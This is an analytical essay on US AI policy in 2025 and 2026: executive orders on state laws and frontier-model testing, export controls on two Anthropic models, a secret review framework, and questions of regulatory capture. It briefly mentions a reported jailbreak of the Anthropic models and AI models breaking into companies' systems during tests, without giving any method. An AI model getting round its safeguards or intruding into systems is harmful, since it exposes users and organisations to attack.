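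In an executive order on December 11, 2025, Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. A president can't cancel a state law by order, so the effect depends on the courts and on how states respond to pressure. The Justice Department has since moved to join xAI's lawsuit against Colorado. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI laws, and Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that none of the three main bills on frontier AI would override stronger state laws.

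The mandate for overriding state laws was weaker than for the repeal. The platform hadn't promised it, and many Republicans in state office opposed it. Supporters pointed to more than 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures, but most bills never pass, so the count doesn't measure what companies have to do. Two laws that a company couldn't both obey would have been better evidence. Large companies had asked for an override before the House acted, which fits yielding to industry, though an administration that disliked regulation probably needed little persuading.

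### What prompted the order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company gave it only to selected partners. O'Brien (2026) reports in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell soon called an urgent meeting with the heads of Wall Street firms. Officials drafted an order on early testing. Trump refused to sign it on May 21 but signed a revised version on June 2.

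The White House's signed order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), says that advanced AI introduces "new national security considerations" but doesn't mention Mythos. Most of its requirements concern cybersecurity. Agencies must strengthen their own defences, help hospitals and banks get better security tools, and set up a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws. They must also develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models."

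Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners," whom the government helps to choose. The order says that this part does not authorise a mandatory licence for AI models.

This looks like learning, because officials had evidence they lacked in January 2025 and the order largely addresses the problem it revealed. One reason for caution is that the evidence came from Anthropic, which David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, had accused in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." But Anthropic was not the only source. OpenAI and the British government's AI Security Institute both tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found it almost as capable as Mythos, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026).

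Incidents are a less likely cause, because the best-known cases of AI models breaking into real companies' systems during tests started to become public at the end of July, after Trump had signed the order.

Political pressure may have contributed to the change. More than 60 Trump loyalists had signed an open letter asking the government to test and approve powerful models before release. Kahn also cites a poll in which 79% of Republican voters favoured government testing, though the group that commissioned it, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns on AI risks. There had been no election since 2024, so a new mandate can't explain the change, but the government could still have been responding to its own voters.

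Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the order but said the administration was redoing something it had "hastily dismantled." He was partly right. Biden's reporting duty bound every developer above a computing threshold, while the new system relies on developers to volunteer, and another year of reports might have shown officials how fast cyber abilities were improving. But the amount of computing a company uses is only a rough guide to what a model can do. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the new order is a sturdier basis for reviewing models because it provides for testing dangerous abilities directly.

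### The calls before the cancelled signing

Trump had invited technology executives to watch him sign the earlier version on May 21. Between the night before and that morning, he spoke to Sacks, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). He called off the signing a few hours beforehand and told reporters he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China.

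Sacks had left his government post in late March but still attended briefings on the draft, where he reportedly said he wouldn't oppose it. Kahn cites a Politico report that Sacks later told Trump that voluntary vetting would work as a licensing system and that a future administration could easily make it mandatory.

Evidence of influence is rarely this direct. Reporters established who called, when, and what one of them argued, and the decision changed within hours. But a source told Axios that the delay was mainly because Trump "just hates regulation." If so, the callers may only have reminded him of what he already thought.

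Their success was also short-lived. The June order cut the period of government access from 90 days to 30 and made few other substantive changes, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico calling the shorter period the AI industry's "latest victory." A LessWrong forum post, *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, includes the opposite view, that the order was a significant loss for Sacks and his allies because so little had changed.

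The cut may be smaller than it seems, because the 30 days end when trusted partners get the model, not when the public does. If the partners then use it for 45 days before the public release, the government will have had access for 75 days, 15 fewer than if it had received the model 90 days before that release.

### Export controls on two Anthropic models

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an *is-informed letter*, a private notice that one company needs a licence for certain exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required a licence before any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use Mythos 5 or its widely available sibling, Fable 5. The company couldn't reliably tell foreign users from American ones, so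 it shut off both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had heard of a *jailbreak*, a way around the model's safeguards. It said the demonstration it had reviewed found only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but the government published no assessment to compare with its account.

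Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He also said that no other department had reviewed it and that the law didn't require such a review (S&P Global, 2026).

The rule against foreign access was poorly suited to the reported jailbreak, which would work for any user, American or foreign. If Anthropic had been able to apply the rule as written, much of the danger would have remained. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls export law a "strained fit" for the case. It adds that a Biden-era rule would have created a specific export category for AI models' files, but that Trump's Commerce Department rescinded it in May 2025. The administration therefore lacked a possible legal tool when it wanted one a year later.

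It is also unclear who wanted the controls. The controls followed warnings from Amazon and other companies that users could jailbreak the models, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Kessler wouldn't confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call." Amazon had reasons both to want the controls and to avoid them, because it builds competing models but is also one of Anthropic's largest investors and sells access to Anthropic's models.

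Another possible explanation, besides learning, yielding or a mandate, is that the administration wanted to punish Anthropic, which it had been fighting in court since the company sought limits on military uses of its models. The government's request two weeks later that OpenAI limit the release of GPT-5.6 counts somewhat against this explanation, although that request was not binding, unlike the order to Anthropic.

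Lutnick let selected partners use Mythos again on June 26. The department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day.

### Licensing in practice?

Conner (2026) called the result a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, published in October by the legal site Lawfare. He had made the argument more fully in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), for the Center for American Progress, a centre-left think tank. He concedes that no single step creates such a system. But after the government stopped Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to begin with a limited preview of GPT-5.6, and on July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given a broad launch the "green light."

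Kessler's testimony supports him. When asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler said companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the order's path. Some on the right share this view with the administration's opponents on the left. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same conclusion in June.

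However, no general legal rule requires a company to get permission before releasing a model. Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a mandatory system that had no basis in statute. Nobody has tested this, because Anthropic complied and OpenAI agreed to wait. Calling the arrangement "licensing" may even be too generous, since an ordinary licensing law would set out the standard applicants had to meet and usually let them appeal.

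### A framework outsiders can't read

The administration finished the voluntary framework at the start of August and did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Only participating companies may see the details. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the participants.

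Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the advocacy group Protect Democracy used the Freedom of Information Act to request the framework, its legal basis and the names of the participants, and sued four government offices on September 1. In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

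Classifying the tests themselves makes sense, because a published list of dangerous abilities could help attackers, and developers could train their models to pass the tests. But this doesn't justify withholding the participants' names or the legal authority for the framework. Campaign groups compared the EU's proposals with what companies had requested, but outsiders can't do the same for this framework without its text.

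That comparison would be useful for judging how the framework treats *open models*, whose files anyone can download. Axios reports that the framework doesn't restrict these models once a developer has released them. Officials may have exempted them because they judged that the government can't recall a file thousands of people already have. The exemption also suits participants that release open models, including Meta and Nvidia, and it means the framework doesn't cover the leading Chinese models. With only a leaked description, an outsider can't tell whether officials considered the security risks or accepted a company's request.

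### Election money, submissions and appointments

AI investors and companies began spending heavily on elections while Congress was debating the override. Leading the Future, the fund that campaigned against Alex Bores in New York, started in August 2025 and said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. Its main backers were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Brockman's wife Anna. The fund favours a single national policy over separate state laws. In February 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to an opposing group, Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards. The New York Times reported the same month that Meta was putting $65 million into its own committees for state elections.

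Leading the Future's money can't explain Trump's repeal of the Biden order or the Senate's removal of the ban on state laws, because the group didn't exist yet. It existed before the December 2025 order against state laws, which gave it some of what it wanted. But its funds didn't prevent the June 2026 order, and Brockman's own company had supported the stricter draft.

Company submissions to the administration's AI action plan are more specific, because they record what each company wanted in March 2025. OpenAI sought relief from state laws and offered to cooperate voluntarily with the federal government in return. Anthropic asked the government to expand its capacity to test models for national security risks and to tighten export controls on chips. Google warned that existing export rules overburdened American cloud companies. The plan, published that July, discouraged federal AI funding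 for states with burdensome rules and told the Commerce Department to evaluate frontier models for security risks. Each of the three companies could find something in the plan that it had asked for, so a table of successful requests would seem to show that all three had captured it.

Several officials came from the industry. Sacks is a venture capitalist, Sriram Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had been an executive at the AI company Scale AI. Their backgrounds could explain the loosening of 2025, but so could the platform Trump had run on. Sacks left his post only weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos, so the effect of the new evidence is hard to separate from that of his departure. His success in May suggests that he lost little influence by leaving office.

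### An industry without one position

| Dispute | One side | The other side |
|---|---|---|
| State AI laws, 2025 | OpenAI and Google asked for a federal override | Anthropic's chief executive opposed the ten-year ban |
| Draft order on testing, May 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI supported it | Musk and Zuckerberg lobbied against it |
| Fable's safeguards, June 2026 | Amazon and others warned about jailbreaks | Anthropic defended the safeguards |
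| Election funds | Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman backed Leading the Future | Anthropic backed Public First Action |

Alliances varied by issue. OpenAI disagreed with Anthropic about state laws but agreed with it about testing. OpenAI also changed its approach, and by May 2026 it was seeking regulation in the states, with the White House's approval, according to people who spoke to Semafor. OpenAI later proposed writing state laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act into federal law, and only then overriding the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that by the end of June some people in the industry wanted to return to Biden-style regulation. That is understandable, since companies can plan around a published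 rule more easily than around private letters.

Carpenter and Moss define capture by the interest of "the regulated industry," but in most of these disputes the industry had no single interest. Any decision by the administration would please some AI companies and disappoint others, so one company's satisfaction is very weak evidence that officials yielded. The divisions also gave officials competing sources of information, which Yackee thought had helped to prevent business from dominating transportation rules.

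Disagreement within an industry doesn't rule out capture. The airlines Stigler described used regulation against would-be competitors, and part of an industry can capture a regulator at the expense of the rest. Anyone alleging capture would have to name the companies, show what they gained and separate their influence from Trump's own views. For the cancelled signing, the companies are known, but they gained only a 12-day delay and a shorter period of access. The companies that asked for an override of state laws got an executive order but no statute.

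The secret framework could matter more in the long run. Participating companies have an advantage over start-ups outside the group because they know how the government will review a new model. They share an interest in keeping that advantage, even when they disagree on other things. While the text stays secret, outsiders can't check whether its terms are harder for newcomers to meet.
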